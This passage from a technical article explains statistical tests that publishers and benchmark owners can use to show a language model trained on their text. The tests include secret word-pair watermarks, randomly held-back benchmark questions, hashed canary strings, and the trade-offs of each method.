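The tests described so far need token probabilities, but Huang and colleagues designed a watermark that a tester can detect from generated text alone. The owner randomly picks 250 pairs of fairly common words as a secret key. A language model then edits the questions so that paired words appear in the same question more often, without changing the answers.

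To test a model, the owner asks it to write thousands of new questions and measures how often each possible pair of words appears together. Suppose 2 per cent of all pairs appear together unusually often. If the model did not train on the edited questions, about five of the 250 secret pairs should be among that 2 per cent, and the probability of finding twelve or more is about 0.005. This calculation depends only on the random draw of the secret pairs, so it holds for any model and any way of generating text.

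With 1,000 edited questions and three epochs of fine-tuning, the test detected training in 58 of 60 runs. Each test used 20,000 generated questions. When the edited questions made up 3.3 per cent of the fine-tuning tokens, the typical p-value was below 0.05 for all four models. At 0.7 per cent, it was below 0.05 only for the two larger models, which have 8 and 9 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues have not tested the method on pretraining, where one owner's text would usually be a much smaller share of the data.

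### Holding back a random share

A publisher can also leave the text as it is and choose at random which part to release. The unreleased part is then a held-out set that differs from the released part only by chance. The tester can apply any score from the earlier sections and get the p-value from a permutation test. The 5 per cent false-positive rate already allows for chance differences between the two parts.

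Braun recommends this for new benchmarks and notes that ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU lack such a set. Researchers later wrote a matching set for the GSM8K mathematics problems at considerable cost, and they still had to show that the new problems were comparable to the originals.

The *Hubble* results for MMLU show roughly how many questions to hold back. The table uses the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens and the Min-K%++ score.

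| Copies of each released question | AUC for one question | Questions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | about 150 |
| 4 | 0.731 | about 16 |
| 16 | 0.943 | 2 or 3 |

The timing of the copies also matters. Smaller *Hubble* models that trained on the inserted texts only during the first quarter of the run showed no memorisation of them at the end. A test with a valid false-positive rate can still miss such texts.

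Developers can randomise too. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that they insert test questions into the training data at known rates. Developers can then use these questions to measure how strongly a detector responds to real exposure, which helps to correct an inflated benchmark score. Outsiders need the developer's help to do this.

### The price of the guarantee

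Most of these methods change the published text or withhold some of it. Readers don't notice the lookalike letters, but the letters break words into unfamiliar tokens. In tests by Rastogi and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 69 per cent of trivia questions correctly in their original form, 66 per cent when they were rephrased and 44 per cent when they contained lookalike letters. When authors reviewed rephrasings of 40 of their own abstracts, they accepted or preferred 28, wanted small changes to 11 and asked for major changes to one. A newspaper might not accept rephrasing of its articles.

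A developer can also remove the marks with a simple program that deletes hidden strings or restores the ordinary letters, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no watermark survives unlimited rewriting. The synonyms that *LexiMark* substitutes are harder to spot. But the method chooses them by a rule instead of a secret random draw, and the tester has to compare the marked text with other marked text that the developer did not use. *LexiMark* therefore increases the test's power but does not fix its false-positive rate in advance.

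The newspaper must be able to prove that it drew its string before seeing the model's losses. If it could choose the string afterward, it could always produce a small p-value. Depositing the string with a third party before publication would prove this. Publishing a hash of the string would also work, because it commits the newspaper to the string without revealing it.

As with syndicated stories, a valid positive result may not show where the developer got the text, because copies on other sites can keep the altered letters or wording. Those copies are less likely to include a string hidden in the code of the newspaper's own pages.

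None of these methods works on the newspaper's existing archive. Even the order test does not apply, because the articles appear in order of date and are not exchangeable. The only remaining option is to test something random that the archive may already contain, such as a long, randomly generated code that the newspaper's software placed on thousands of pages. If the newspaper knows how the software generated the code, it can generate others the same way and test the real one against them, as Wei and colleagues did with the hashes in BLOOM.
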